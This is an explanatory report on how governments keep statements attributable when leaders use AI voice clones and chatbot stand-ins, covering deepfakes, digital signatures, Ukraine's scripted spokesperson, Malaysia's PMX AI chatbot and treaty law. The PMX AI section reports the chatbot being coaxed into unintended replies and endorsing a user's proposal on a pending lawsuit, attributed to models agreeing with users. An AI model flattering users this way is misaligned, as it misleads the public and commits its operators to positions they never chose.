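# Keeping official statements attributable when leaders use AI stand-ins

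## What makes a statement official and what an AI stand-in changes

Governments speak through people who hold office. When a president gives a speech, a ministry publishes a note or a spokesperson answers a question, other governments, armed forces and investors act on the words, so they need to know which words the government meant to issue. AI systems that copy a person's voice and face have made this harder. Forgers use them to fake statements by leaders, and some leaders now use them openly to reach audiences and speak languages they otherwise could not. A statement is *attributable* when outsiders can use evidence to trace it to the person or office responsible for it. Diplomats, lawyers, military commanders and traders all depend on being able to do this, and each group has its own ways of checking.

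The dissertation *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025) describes a video that appeared on YouTube in April 2024. It showed still pictures of Chinese ships in the South China Sea while a voice like that of Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said he had told his soldiers to "retaliate against China if necessary". China and the Philippines were in dispute over those waters, and Philippine and American forces were just starting a joint exercise. Anyone in Beijing who heard the clip would have had to decide whether it was an order, a leak, a bluff or a fake.

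On the evening of 23 April, the Presidential Communications Office called the recording a deepfake and said, "No such directive exists nor has been made." Esguerra (2024) reported the statement for the state news agency in *PCO warns vs. PBBM ‘deepfake’ asking AFP to act against another nation*. By then the clip had been public for three or four days, according to Zagrusvon's estimate. The estimate relies on surviving traces because the channel that posted the clip is gone.

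The denial claims that the voice is synthetic and that there was no order. Either claim could be true without the other, since a government can give a secret order and also face a fake recording of it. A government whose real order had leaked would have had good reason to publish the same denial. Denying that a statement was one's own, truthfully or not, is *repudiation*, and an honest repudiation looks the same to outsiders as a dishonest one. VERA Files' *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte’s gentlemen’s agreement with China treason fake* cited the denial and also compared the clip with Marcos's earlier statements. The voice in the clip called a reported understanding between Marcos's predecessor and China treason, while Marcos himself had only called it "horrifying". The denial and the comparison are good reasons to think the clip is fake, but both come from outside the recording.

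### Five questions about a message

"Is it real?" is too blunt a question for a message like this. It breaks up into five:

- *Origin*: who sent it?
- *Integrity*: did anyone alter it on the way?
- *Authorship*: who composed the words?
- *Authority*: did someone entitled to speak for the state decide to issue them?
- *Freshness*: is the statement current, or has it expired, or has the sender withdrawn it?

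*Authentication*, in the technical sense, covers origin and integrity only. An *authorised statement* is one for which the answer on authority is yes.

Confirming where a statement came from does not establish that it is unaltered, and neither fact establishes who composed it. A recording from the president's own press office may lose a sentence before the public hears it, and the text of a file that arrives intact may have been composed by the leader, a speechwriter or a language model.

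A minister can write a statement without having the authority to make it for the state. This is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that a minister who writes something has also decided it on the state's behalf. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Mohammad Asif, tweeted a reminder to Israel that Pakistan "is a Nuclear state too". He was responding to a fabricated article about an Israeli nuclear threat, which got the Israeli minister's name wrong, according to *Fake News, Real Consequences* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington. The reply came from Asif's account and was in his own words, but The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* reports that a Pakistani diplomat complained he had consulted nobody first. Whether a defence minister has to consult anyone before making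 such a statement depends on the country's law and custom, so examining the tweet can't settle it. Asif later deleted the tweet, so screenshots of it are genuine but out of date.

Forgers can also exploit a statement's apparent age. *On the Horizon* (Horvitz, 2022), a Microsoft computer scientist's paper on where deepfakes were heading, describes campaigns that plant material under false dates, or post it quietly and cite it later. In its example, a false story about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine and bioweapons appeared in an obscure corner of YouTube in November 2021. When Russia invaded the following February, ten news sites that Russia controlled or heavily influenced correctly dated the story but cited it as a known finding "from last year".

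### The microphone test of August 1984

The hardest example for anyone who hopes to tell from a recording whether a statement is official dates from 1984 and involves no AI. On 11 August, Ronald Reagan was at his ranch in California, about to give a weekly radio address that opened with the news that he had signed a piece of legislation. During the sound check he parodied that opening for the technicians, saying he had signed legislation to outlaw Russia forever and adding, "We begin bombing in five minutes." The line to radio stations across the country was already open, and many of them were recording. None broadcast the joke live, but it was in print within two days.

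The voice and the words were Reagan's, the words probably more so than in most of his speeches. The integrity of the record was less certain at first. Press' *‘Off the record’ remark recorded* (1984), an Associated Press dispatch in a New Zealand newspaper, gave two slightly different wordings from two sources, and no copy of the tape was available. If a foreign intelligence service had obtained the tape and run the best voice analysis available today, it would have correctly found that the speaker was the president and that the recording was unedited. If it had relied on that analysis alone, it would also have concluded that war was minutes away.

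The joke lacked authority, and the people who heard it live could tell because they knew the setting. It was a microphone check, and under rules agreed between the White House and the networks, anything the president said during one was off the record. That context is the first thing lost when someone passes on a clip. The White House then made things slightly worse when its spokesman, Anson Franklin, would neither confirm nor deny the remark, saying "we do not discuss it". If a rule treats words as unsaid, the government can't say in public that they meant nothing. American officials eventually assured Moscow that the remark reflected neither policy nor military intentions. Reagan didn't explain it until November, when he said on the campaign trail that it was satire aimed at people who painted him as a warmonger. In NZPA-AP's *Reagan defends ‘bombing’ joke*, he insists that he made it "in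 the privacy of a room" and partly blames the media for spreading it.

The five-minute limit happened to help somewhat, because it had expired two days before anyone could read the joke in a newspaper.

The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* relayed a Japanese newspaper's report that on 15 August the Soviet Far Eastern army sent a coded signal from Vladivostok declaring a state of war with the United States, then withdrew it half an hour later. American forces in Japan went on high alert. They looked for preparations for an attack and found none, which was more informative than the signal itself. The US National Security Agency later described the sender to a congressman as a wayward operator. If that is right, the signal did come from the Soviet military, but apparently without any authority. Nobody has shown that the earlier joke prompted it.

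### Stand-ins, impersonations and the trouble with consent

An *AI stand-in* is an AI system that speaks in a leader's name, face or voice with the leader's consent. An *impersonation* is the same imitation without consent, as in the Marcos clip. The same software can produce both, and the sound and picture don't show whether the leader consented.

Stand-ins differ in who composes the words. A *scripted avatar* delivers text that people wrote and approved beforehand. A *conversational clone* composes its own answers, so nobody has approved the words when they go out. Malaysia's PMX AI, which the prime minister's launch video presents as "a digital extension of myself", appears to be a conversational clone, judging by The Straits Times' *Malaysia PM Anwar to debut an AI double that sounds just like him* (2026). The same article mentions a South Korean presidential candidate, Lee Jae Myung,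 whose avatar answered voters' questions, and the use of AI by Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine and Narendra Modi of India to address people in several languages. Translation falls between the two types, because the leader composes the speech but the system composes the translated version. Unless someone fluent in the second language checks that version, the audience hears words that nobody has approved.

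Some political AI systems do not imitate a leader. Albania's AI "minister", Diella, has its own name, so the public will not mistake it for the prime minister, though the question of authority still arises. Audiences can tell little from watching such systems about how their answers are produced. In March 2023, Romania's government introduced Ion, an AI "councillor", with what appeared to be a live dialogue between the machine and the prime minister. Kayser-Bril recounts in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the dialogue later turned out to have been staged. An official could just as easily present a clone's improvised answer as a prepared text.

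When a leader has no AI stand-in, a clip with a synthetic voice can usually be dismissed because the leader did not speak. This argument was half of the Philippine denial; the other half was that no such order existed. Once a leader has an official clone, a clip can be official even though the leader did not speak, so the first argument fails. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 synthetic clips of a leader are circulating, 950 from the official stand-in and 50 from forgers. A perfect deepfake detector would flag all 1,000 without separating official from forged, and 95 percent of its alarms would be for official clips. Horvitz doubted that detectors would keep up in any case, since a generator can be trained against a detector until the detector fails. If the Philippine leader had had an official stand-in, only the denial that the order existed would still have been useful.

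A stand-in can also go wrong without any forgery. A user might coax it into making a threat, or it might misinterpret a question and announce a policy that does not exist. The words come unaltered from the official system, but the government can blame a system error, an explanation that may be both true and convenient. Horvitz, like others, warned of the *liar's dividend*, the benefit a speaker gets from calling genuine evidence fake once fakes are common. A clone makes it even easier to avoid responsibility, since the speaker can concede that the recording is genuine and still disown it.

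Horvitz also imagined a human operator behind an impersonation, ready to take over from the software at a crucial moment, such as agreeing to a proposal during a video call. He had attackers in mind, but an office running a legitimate clone could work the same way. Only some of the sentences in a conversation would then have a human author, and the person at the other end would not notice the switch.

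### What a digital signature settles

The standard tool for checking messages is the *digital signature*, a code that the signer makes with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Suppose a president's office wants to publish a signed statement.

1. Its software computes a *hash* of the text, a number that depends on every character. If one comma changes, a different number comes out, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash.
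2. The office holds a pair of linked keys. It guards the secret key and publishes the public key.
3. From the hash and the secret key the software calculates the signature, which is another number, and the office publishes it alongside the text.
4. A reader's software computes the hash of the text as it arrived, then uses the public key to check that the signature fits that hash.

In a small example of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the public key is the pair 3233 and 17, and the secret key is 2753. If a statement's hash is 2790, the office raises 2790 to the power 2753 and divides by 3233. The remainder, 65, is the signature. Any reader can check it by raising 65 to the power 17 and dividing by 3233, which leaves a remainder of 2790, the same as the hash. If someone had changed the text, its hash would be different and wouldn't match. A forger would need the secret key, and working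 it out requires the factors of 3233. Those are easy to find (61 and 53), so real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits.

A valid signature establishes a statement's integrity but only part of its origin. It shows that the signer had the secret key, but the reader must learn from another source that the key belongs to the president's office, and must trust that nobody has stolen it. Horvitz describes a similarly narrow guarantee for signed media files, such as those with Content Credentials, which is that nobody has changed the file beyond what its record shows and that the holder of the key made or modified that record. A signature does not establish authorship. It helps establish freshness only if the office puts a date or serial number into the text before signing and the reader looks at it, because last year's statement will always pass the signature check.

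Authority depends on who can use the signing key, and when. If two officials must agree before anyone takes the key out of a safe, a valid signature is decent evidence that someone decided to issue the statement. If the key sits on a clone's server and signs each answer automatically, every answer will carry a valid signature, including any that would horrify the leader. Similarly, if the equipment at Reagan's ranch had signed its audio automatically in 1984, his joke would have carried a valid signature.

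Signatures make a statement harder to disown. An office cannot easily claim that a signed text came from a stranger. It has to say that someone stole its key or that its own system failed, and either explanation is embarrassing.

### Why ghostwriters seldom caused this trouble

Leaders have always delivered words that other people wrote, and this rarely confused anyone because a statement's authority never depended on who wrote it. A speechwriter's draft has no standing until the leader reads it out or signs it, and a spokesperson speaks under their own name, from a known office. Franklin's refusal to discuss the bombing joke was unhelpful, but everyone knew that it came from him and that he was answering for the White House. When a spokesperson makes a mistake, reporters can ask that person and their superiors who cleared the remark.

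Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, has used the same AI agent as both a ghostwriter and a clone. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how he trained it on his interviews, his writing and internal company messages. He used it to help him compose drafts, which he could read before anyone else did. Then he let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees. It presumably imitated him as well as before, but employees now received statements he had not seen, and they could not tell which of them he would stand by.

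Launching a clone does not show that anybody decided on any particular sentence it produces, even if the launch counts as the leader approving its answers in advance. Albania has something like this advance approval in writing for Diella. In a decree of September 2025, quoted by Kayser-Bril, the prime minister, Edi Rama, "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. This gives outsiders a name, which goes a long way towards making the system's output attributable. Nobody will mind the lack of a specific decision if the sentence is about an office's opening hours. But if it is a threat, the receiver wants to know whether someone who commands forces has made up their mind, and a general acceptance of responsibility for the software does not show that.

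## Ukraine's scripted spokesperson and Malaysia's conversational prime minister

Ukraine's foreign ministry and Malaysia's prime minister have each used an AI system to speak to the public for them. Ukrainian officials write and check the words before their system delivers them. The Malaysian system generated its own replies and lasted about a day.

### Victoria Shi and the QR code

On 1 May 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, a computer-generated spokeswoman who comments on consular matters, such as help for Ukrainians in trouble abroad. A week earlier, the ministry had suspended most consular services for men of fighting age living outside the country, so a false consular announcement could have done real harm.

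The surname Shi comes from the Ukrainian abbreviation for artificial intelligence. The spokesperson's face is modelled on Rosalie Nombre, a singer and influencer who let the project team film and digitise her for free. According to the ministry's announcement, carried in Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA launches AI to inform on consular issues* (2024), Nombre and Shi are "two different persons" and only Shi comments for the consular service. The ministry had good reason to spell this out, because Nombre looks like its spokesperson and can say what she likes.

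Shi is a scripted avatar, but an unusual one, because it speaks for a ministry and copies no leader. Panorama.am's *Ukraine unveils world's first AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson* (2024), relaying the Guardian, quotes the press service as saying that Shi's statements are "written and verified by real people". AI supplies only the visual part. In *Ukraine's AI Spokesperson*, Furlong presented an interview with Shi for the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, which included an answer about never getting tired. If the ministry's account is right, someone on its side wrote that answer, and the interview was a written exchange presented through an avatar.

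Every genuine video of Shi carries a QR code that should lead to the text of the same comment on the ministry's official site. According to Odessa Journal's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs has introduced a digital persona*, the ministry's rule is that a video is not authentic if it has no such code or the code leads to another site.

The QR code helps against a forger who leaves it out, and against one who links to a lookalike site if the viewer reads the address closely. It does much less against a forger who copies a genuine code. Anyone can take the code from a real video about passport fees and paste it into a fake in which Shi tells men abroad to report for military service. The code then leads to a real page on the ministry's site, and viewers will catch the fake only if they read the page and notice that it is about passport fees. If the ministry signed the video file, software could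 detect the substitution. With the QR code, viewers have to detect it themselves, and most people who scan a code and see a government logo probably won't read the page closely.

A genuine video can also fail the check. ITC.ua's *Meet Victoria, the AI avatar of the Ukrainian Foreign Ministry* describes plans to send the clips quickly to television channels and also mentions radio. A broadcaster who crops the picture may cut off the code, and radio listeners have no code to scan.

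The ministry has built a *second-channel check*, which confirms a message by a separate route that a forger of the first is unlikely to control. The video may reach people from anywhere, but the text comes from the ministry's own site. A cautious viewer would ignore the code and type in the ministry's address by hand, because whoever made the video also chose where its code leads. Either way, the check depends on the site, and someone who controls the site can supply a page to match any fake. Hackers defaced it in January 2022 along with dozens of other Ukrainian government sites, and the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Strengthened Cybersecurity for Ukraine's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Diplomatic Services* (2026) reports a working-group meeting that January on protecting the ministry's systems. The ministry can also delete a page, after which a genuine video fails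 the check.

It is still a good design, mainly because the page is the official statement and the video only illustrates it. Someone at the ministry had to decide to publish the page. If the avatar garbles a word, readers can rely on the text for what the ministry meant.

### PMX AI's day on WhatsApp

No written statement backed PMX AI's replies. Anwar Ibrahim, Malaysia's tenth prime minister (hence the X), launched the avatar on 18 July 2026 with a superhero-themed video on his social media accounts. SAYS's *You Can Now Chat With PMX AI On WhatsApp. Here's His Number* (2026) quotes the post, in which he asked Malaysians to bring their "views, concerns, and aspirations" to the avatar on WhatsApp.

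The Malaysian company Zetrix AI, formerly MyEG, built the chatbot on a platform called Avatar.inc and trained it on Anwar's speeches and writings and his government's policy record. According to The Straits Times, the company also kept adding his latest remarks so that the chatbot's replies would stay close to his own. Anwar presumably chose to say most of what is in that material, but a language model can combine two remarks on separate subjects from different years into a position he never held.

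PMX AI opened its chats with an introduction, which Wong (2026) quoted in full in *PMX AI goes offline a day after launch*. It included a promise to reflect the prime minister's "voice, values, and perspective with fidelity", followed by the disclaimer "I am not the man himself". Probably few users thought that Anwar was typing, but they might well have wondered whether a reply about taxes was government policy, and the introduction didn't answer that question. Because it appeared at the start of a chat, it would also be missing from a screenshot of the tenth message.

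Screenshots of odd replies soon spread on X and Threads. One user got the chatbot to write code for displaying a PDF file. Another asked it a series of hard questions that allowed only a yes or a no, and it answered no when asked whether to vote for Anwar again. The caption on that post read that the AI "asked me to not vote for Anwar again", which overstated a one-word answer to a forced question.

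The exchange most likely to worry a government lawyer was with James Chin, a political scientist. He asked about Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo with a long-running claim to 40 percent of the federal revenue raised there. The federal government was appealing against a High Court ruling on the claim. PMX AI at first repeated the government's position, and Chin called it a "taichi expert" for dodging. But when he proposed that the government start paying in instalments, the chatbot called this "a fair and practical suggestion" that "merits serious consideration". If the prime minister had said this during the appeal, it would have been news and possibly a concession. The chatbot's answer may mean very little, because language models tend to agree with their users. Whether a chatbot's promise can bind its owner is a separate legal question.

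PMX AI still did well as an information service when Wong tested it with simple questions about the current administration. Wong found no factual errors and judged it considerably better than MyGOV AI, the chatbot the government launched and withdrew in 2025. MyGOV AI returned in August 2026 with the ability to retrieve a citizen's own government records, but SoyaCincau's *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (2026) found that it still failed on basic questions. However, MyGOV AI doesn't speak as Anwar, so nobody will read its mistakes as his opinions.

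PMX AI was offline by the evening of 19 July. A notice attributed the outage to system upgrades and said the chatbot would return at eight the next evening, but it did not. People who later wrote to the number got an automatic reply about "finishing touches", according to SAYS's *PMX AI Temporarily Taken Offline*. The Star's *Work still under way on PMX AI avatar* (2026) reported that Anwar said on 28 July that work was continuing. Business Today's *PMX AI Avatar Undergoing Upgrades, Says Anwar* quotes him more fully: "We are still working on it. I only just tried it." If he meant this literally, he had introduced the chatbot to the country as an extension of himself before trying it. It was still offline on 21 September, when Kamarulzaman and Morden (2026), in *Error 404*, tried to find the people responsible.

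### Government or party?

Kamarulzaman and Morden asked for the terms of the agreement between Zetrix and Parti Keadilan Rakyat (PKR), Anwar's party, which had reportedly initiated the project. Zetrix declined to comment, and neither the party's leaders nor the prime minister's office responded.

Stan (2026), in *Malaysia's PM is launching an AI clone of himself*, describes PMX AI both as something Anwar's government was about to release and as a project of his party, and there is evidence for each. The prime minister's office produced the launch video, and the chatbot's introduction listed explaining government policies as its first job. But CNA's *In superhero-themed video, PM Anwar launches AI avatar* (2026) reports that, according to Zetrix, the avatar's tasks would include talking to voters and gathering "ground sentiment", which sounds like party work. Malaysia must hold an election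 by early 2028.

Attributing the Sabah reply depends on who ran the chatbot. The reply came from a party to the lawsuit if the prime minister's office ran it, or from a campaign tool if PKR did. Sum Dek Joe, policy spokesperson of the political group Bersama, told the two reporters that there was nothing inherently wrong with Zetrix building a chatbot for PKR. But Sum objected that Zetrix is a major government contractor, and that doing such work for a ruling party without disclosing who pays "tends to blur the line" between office and party. Albania has a decree that makes its prime minister responsible for Diella, but nobody published anything comparable for PMX AI.

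### Why nobody could check the screenshots

Anyone can edit a screenshot. An even easier way to fake one is to save a friend's number as "PMX AI", have the friend type something outrageous, and take a screenshot of the chat, which then needs no editing.

WhatsApp authenticates messages only for the two ends of a chat. Each message travels with a code computed from a key that both ends hold. The user can rely on that code because only the chatbot's end also has the key. But the user could have computed the same code for a message that the chatbot never sent, so even handing over all the data on the phone would not prove the exchange to a sceptic.

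Asking the chatbot the same question again would not have settled much either. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer. Replies also depend on earlier parts of the conversation, which a screenshot may leave out. Zetrix was also updating the system while it ran, and may have been fixing the embarrassing replies as they appeared. The chatbot was unavailable after the evening of 19 July.

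Fact-checkers can't reliably identify a forged clone reply by comparing it with the leader's earlier statements, the way they checked the Marcos clip. A recording of a leader that is wildly out of character is evidence of forgery, but a clone's reply that is equally out of character may be either a forgery or a malfunction, and users were trying hard to cause malfunctions.

Most of the replies were probably genuine. Chin is a known academic who put his name to his exchange. Kamarulzaman and Morden treat it as fact that users got the bot to respond in unintended ways, and the company took it offline within a day, as one would expect if it had found embarrassing replies in its own records. But SAYS was right to call the screenshots "purported". Only the operator was likely to hold full records, and even that is a guess. When Wong asked about privacy, the chatbot said that such platforms typically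 keep logs but that it could not give details for its own case, and it referred him to Avatar.inc.

Malaysian police had already found five deepfake videos promoting investment scams in March 2025, and Anwar was among the people impersonated, according to *PDRM Found Deepfake Videos Of Anwar Ibrahim Linked To Scams* (Chee, 2025). From 18 July 2026, a talking AI Anwar could also be the official one, and to find out, people had to compare the phone number with the link in Anwar's own post.

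### What a signed public log would have changed

The operator could have made the replies checkable. A workable scheme extends the digital signature with a public list, much as web browsers already use public logs to catch wrongly issued website certificates:

1. For each reply, the chatbot's server bundles together the reply, the conversation that led to it, the time, a serial number and a random string. It computes a hash of the bundle.
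2. It signs the hash and sends the user the signature and the rest of the bundle along with the reply.
3. It adds the hash to a public list. Each entry also incorporates the hash of the entry before it, so changing entry 5,000 would change entry 5,001 and every one after that.
4. Newspapers, universities or rival parties keep copies of the list, so the operator can't quietly replace it with a new one.

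A user who wants others to believe a screenshot publishes the bundle and the signature with it. Anyone can then recompute the hash, check the signature and find the entry in the list. Someone who invented the reply will have no valid signature. Users can still keep their chats private, since the list contains only hashes. The random string protects very short replies. Without it, a snoop could hash a few thousand likely exchanges and see which appeared in the list.

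Putting the whole conversation in the bundle would have helped with the question about voting for Anwar, because the user could then have proved that the answer was "No" only by also revealing the instruction to answer yes or no.

The signature alone would let a user prove that a reply was genuine, even if the operator had left the reply out of the list. The list adds a date that nobody can change afterwards. If the reply was already listed on 18 July, the operator can't blame it on a thief who stole the signing key on 25 July.

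Even with a public log, most people would go on sharing plain screenshots, and a proof published three days later would not reach everyone who saw them. A log would also not have shown whether Anwar agreed with a reply. It would have proved that his official clone called instalments for Sabah fair, and he would then have had to defend or disown the remark. An operator may well prefer to leave people unsure what the clone said. Zetrix had the skills to build a log, since through MyEG it also develops Malaysia's national blockchain infrastructure, and a blockchain is a very similar kind of public list.

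### Zayed, and two politicians in custody

In other cases outsiders can't tell whether a stand-in is scripted or a clone. The National's *Meet Zayed, the AI-generated UAE government spokesman spreading country's message* reported in June 2026 that the International Affairs Office at the United Arab Emirates' Presidential Court had a lifelike new spokesman. The official announcement, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *International Affairs Office at UAE Presidential Court launches Zayed, an AI-powered spokesperson*, describes Zayed as delivering "content and strategic messaging", which suggests a script. But Emirates 24|7's *UAE launches AI-powered 'Zayed' spokesperson to transform government communication* refers to "real-time, interactive and intelligent communication", which suggests a clone.

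TechPlugged's *UAE Presidential Court's International Affairs Office Launches 'Zayed', an AI-Powered Spokesperson* notes that the office did not detail the technology. The office's announcement also gave no rule for recognising a genuine Zayed video. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Introduces AI-Generated Spokesperson for International Outreach*, Zayed is expected to communicate the office's policy positions to audiences abroad. A foreign diplomat who hears one of those positions would be wise to call the office before reporting it home.

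Politicians in custody have a stronger reason than most to use a stand-in, and their audiences have a harder time checking it. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, played a roughly four-minute speech in his cloned voice at an online rally. The party said Khan had passed notes out through his lawyers and his team had turned them into a script for the software. In February 2024 it released another message in the same voice, claiming victory in the general election. If the party's account is accurate, these were scripted statements with a real author. But the evidence came almost entirely from the people who carried the notes and wrote the scripts. Khan could correct a sentence only when he was allowed to speak to outsiders, who were often the same lawyers.

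Erion Veliaj, the mayor of Tirana, appeared on Instagram as an AI avatar in October 2026 while in detention awaiting trial on corruption and money-laundering allegations. IBTimes UK's *Albanian Mayor Leads From Prison With Help From an AI Avatar* (2026) describes a digital Veliaj in front of the Albanian and municipal flags, calling his custody "hostage-taking" and pledging free school lunches. Instagram labelled the video as AI content. The label is accurate, but everybody knew that Veliaj could not have filmed himself at a desk with flags. A parent in Tirana would want to know whether he approved the pledge and whether the city will act on it. The flags suggest that he is speaking as mayor, but the complaint about custody reads like a defendant's statement.

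### Synthetic clips from official accounts

The account that posts a clip does not always show whether the statement in it is official. In late September 2025 President Donald Trump's account on Truth Social, his own network, posted a video in the style of a Fox News report. In it an AI-generated Trump announced hospitals equipped with "medbeds" and a card that would give every American access to them. Medbeds come from a conspiracy theory that the authorities are hiding beds that can cure any illness. Fox said that it had never broadcast such a report. The video disappeared within about a day. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, then said that the president had seen the video, posted it and taken it down, as he was entitled to do.

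Trump did post the video, but the programme it announced did not exist, and it is not publicly known who wrote the words he appears to speak in it. The video is not clearly a "stand-in" or an "impersonation", because whoever made it may not have had permission, but Trump then published it himself. Leavitt confirmed that he chose to post it but did not explain what he meant by doing so. Deleting the video did not, by itself, tell patients who had believed the announcement that it was false.

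A year later, the Russian embassy in South Africa shared an AI-generated selfie of Vladimir Putin with other leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. This was a milder case, because the selfie contained no promises and perhaps nobody mistook it for a photograph. Euronews' *Russia shares AI-generated Putin selfie as use of artificial content spreads* (2026) describes it as part of a growing trend among public figures and institutions, which researchers say can undermine public trust. Checking an official account is also the easiest second-channel check available to ordinary people, and it becomes less useful each time an official account posts something that never happened.

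### The makers' case, and a pope who refused

The people who build and commission these systems argue first that they extend a leader's reach. "No leader can be everywhere, at every moment," the narration of Anwar's launch video begins, and Marketing-Interactive's *Can AI avatars bring politicians and citizens closer?* describes an avatar that is supposed to listen to concerns and explore ideas with citizens. The makers also point to language. PMX AI worked in English and Malay and, according to The Straits Times, could follow regional dialects and slang. A villager who would never write to a ministry in formal Malay might well send a WhatsApp message.

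Zetrix also planned for the avatar to provide services, such as renewing a driving licence by sending a payment link, confirming the payment and moving on to the next step. It was also meant to suggest courses to students and guide people towards training and jobs. Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister when Shi launched, argued that an avatar saves time and that diplomats in a country at war have more important work than recording videos. The Emirati office hopes that Zayed will appeal to younger generations.

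Kuleba's argument holds up because Shi saves filming time with little loss of clarity. The argument from services is also sound, but it supports building a good chatbot, which can renew a licence without the prime minister's face. The face attracts people who would otherwise ignore a government website, which may be useful, but it also makes every mistake look like the prime minister's. As for listening, Wong could not establish whether anyone in government would read what users told PMX AI. When he raised an issue, the chatbot tended to send him to another agency.

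Pope Leo XIV has refused to have an AI stand-in. In an interview with his biographer Elise Ann Allen, published in September 2025, he said someone had asked him to authorise an artificial pope, so that anyone could sign on to a website and have a personal audience with it. "I'm not going to authorize that," he said, adding that a pope is high on the list of people who shouldn't be represented by an avatar. His main reason was that human life gets its meaning from people meeting one another, which a simulated audience only imitates. He also worried about a world in which people can no longer tell what is true. An acquaintance had already asked whether he was all right after seeing a fake video of him falling down a flight of stairs.

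As long as the pope refuses to authorize an AI version of himself, Catholics can tell that any AI pope answering their questions is an impersonation, without checking a QR code, signature or log. One can still disagree with him about the value of a simulated audience, particularly for someone who will never get to Rome.

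## When a leader's words bind the state

A government can bind its country under international law with a single spoken sentence. PMX AI's remark about Sabah went to an academic and concerned a domestic lawsuit. But if a foreign ambassador had asked the chatbot about a border, lawyers would have had to decide whether its answer was a promise by Malaysia.

### Who can speak for a state

Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out who can represent a state in making a treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so at every step because of the offices they hold. Ambassadors can adopt the text of a treaty with the country where they serve, and delegates to a conference can adopt a text there. Most other people need "full powers", a document from their government naming them as its representative.

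If someone signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirms it. Lawyers often cite a 1951 convention on the naming of cheeses. A delegate at Stresa signed it for both Norway and Sweden, though apparently only Norway had authorised him. Both countries later ratified it.

A state can also bind itself alone, with no treaty and nothing in return. The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in ten Guiding Principles, which draw mostly on court judgments. A declaration can bind the state if:

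- the state makes it publicly, or addresses it directly to the state concerned;
- its terms are clear and specific;
- the person making it has the power to commit the state;
- it shows an intention to be bound.

The three office-holders in Article 7 automatically have the power to bind their state. Other ministers and officials may have it within their own fields, if their state has authorised them. Khawaja Mohammad Asif might therefore have been able to commit Pakistan on a defence matter, but he promised nothing in his tweet to Israel.

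A spoken promise can bind a state just as a written one can. If the promise is unclear, it must be interpreted narrowly, and a state that has bound itself cannot withdraw arbitrarily. Domestic limits on a minister's power may not release the state either. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note later proved void in Colombian law because he had no authority to make such a commitment, but the International Law Commission observes that Colombia has not challenged it internationally.

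### Ihlen's promise and the French announcements

In July 1919 the Danish envoy in Christiania, now Oslo, called on Nils Claus Ihlen, Norway's foreign minister. Denmark wanted other countries to recognise its sovereignty over the whole of Greenland and was confident that Norway would make no difficulties. It was also ready not to oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen. Ihlen said the question would be examined. Eight days later he told the envoy that Norway "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question", then recorded this in a minute and initialled it.

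Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland in 1931, and Denmark took it to the Permanent Court of International Justice. In the 1933 judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, the judges considered it "beyond all dispute" that a reply like Ihlen's, given by a foreign minister on a question within his remit, binds his country. Because Ihlen had used the future tense, they found that he had promised not to obstruct Danish sovereignty but had not recognised it at that moment. Norway objected that he would have refused if he had known that Denmark planned to extend its trade monopoly to the whole island. The judges rejected this objection, and Denmark won by twelve votes to two.

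Lawyers still argue about whether Ihlen's statement was a one-sided promise, given what Denmark was offering over Spitsbergen. Anzilotti, one of the two dissenting judges, treated the request and the reply as an agreement between the two countries. But nobody in court disputed what Ihlen had said. Norway itself produced his minute, and the Danish envoy had reported the conversation to Copenhagen on the same day. Matching records from two governments with opposite interests are far better evidence than a screenshot.

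The second judgment, *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), came from that court's successor, the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Australia and New Zealand had sued to stop France's atmospheric nuclear tests over the South Pacific. France refused to appear. During 1974, French officials announced the end of the atmospheric tests in a communiqué from the president's office, a diplomatic note, a letter, a press conference and a speech to the UN General Assembly. The defence minister made the last of these statements on 11 October. The judges held that the statements together bound France, though perhaps no single one would have done so.

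Australia did not think France had made a binding promise. Its attorney-general told the judges in July that the communiqué could not be read as a "firm, explicit and binding undertaking". In September he told the Australian Senate that "in legal terms, Australia has nothing from the French Government" to protect it against further tests. The ICJ ruled without reopening the hearings to let Australia comment on France's later statements. It held that France was bound and that there was nothing left to decide, because Australia had what it wanted.

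*Word Made Law*, a commentary on the case, argues that the judges chose to avoid deciding whether the tests were illegal, and that France might well have ignored a ruling against it. If so, the judges had a reason to find that France had made a binding promise, and the case is weaker evidence that other judges would find one as readily.

A later case supports that caution. In 1975 Mali's president told a news agency that his government would accept a mediation commission's ruling on its border even if the line ran through Bamako, the capital. Mali's lawyers later dismissed the remark as the sort of witticism politicians make at press conferences. Although the president held the right office, spoke in public and was fairly specific, an ICJ chamber found in 1986 that he had not intended to bind Mali.

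### Could a stand-in make a promise?

A scripted avatar raises little difficulty, because the form of a statement doesn't affect whether it binds the state. If Ukraine's foreign minister approved a text containing a commitment and had Victoria Shi read it out, Ukraine would be bound just as if a press officer had posted the text.

A conversational clone is the difficult case. Suppose a president's official clone tells a neighbouring country's ambassador that dredging near a disputed reef will stop by March. The statement is clear and specific, and it comes from a system the president launched.

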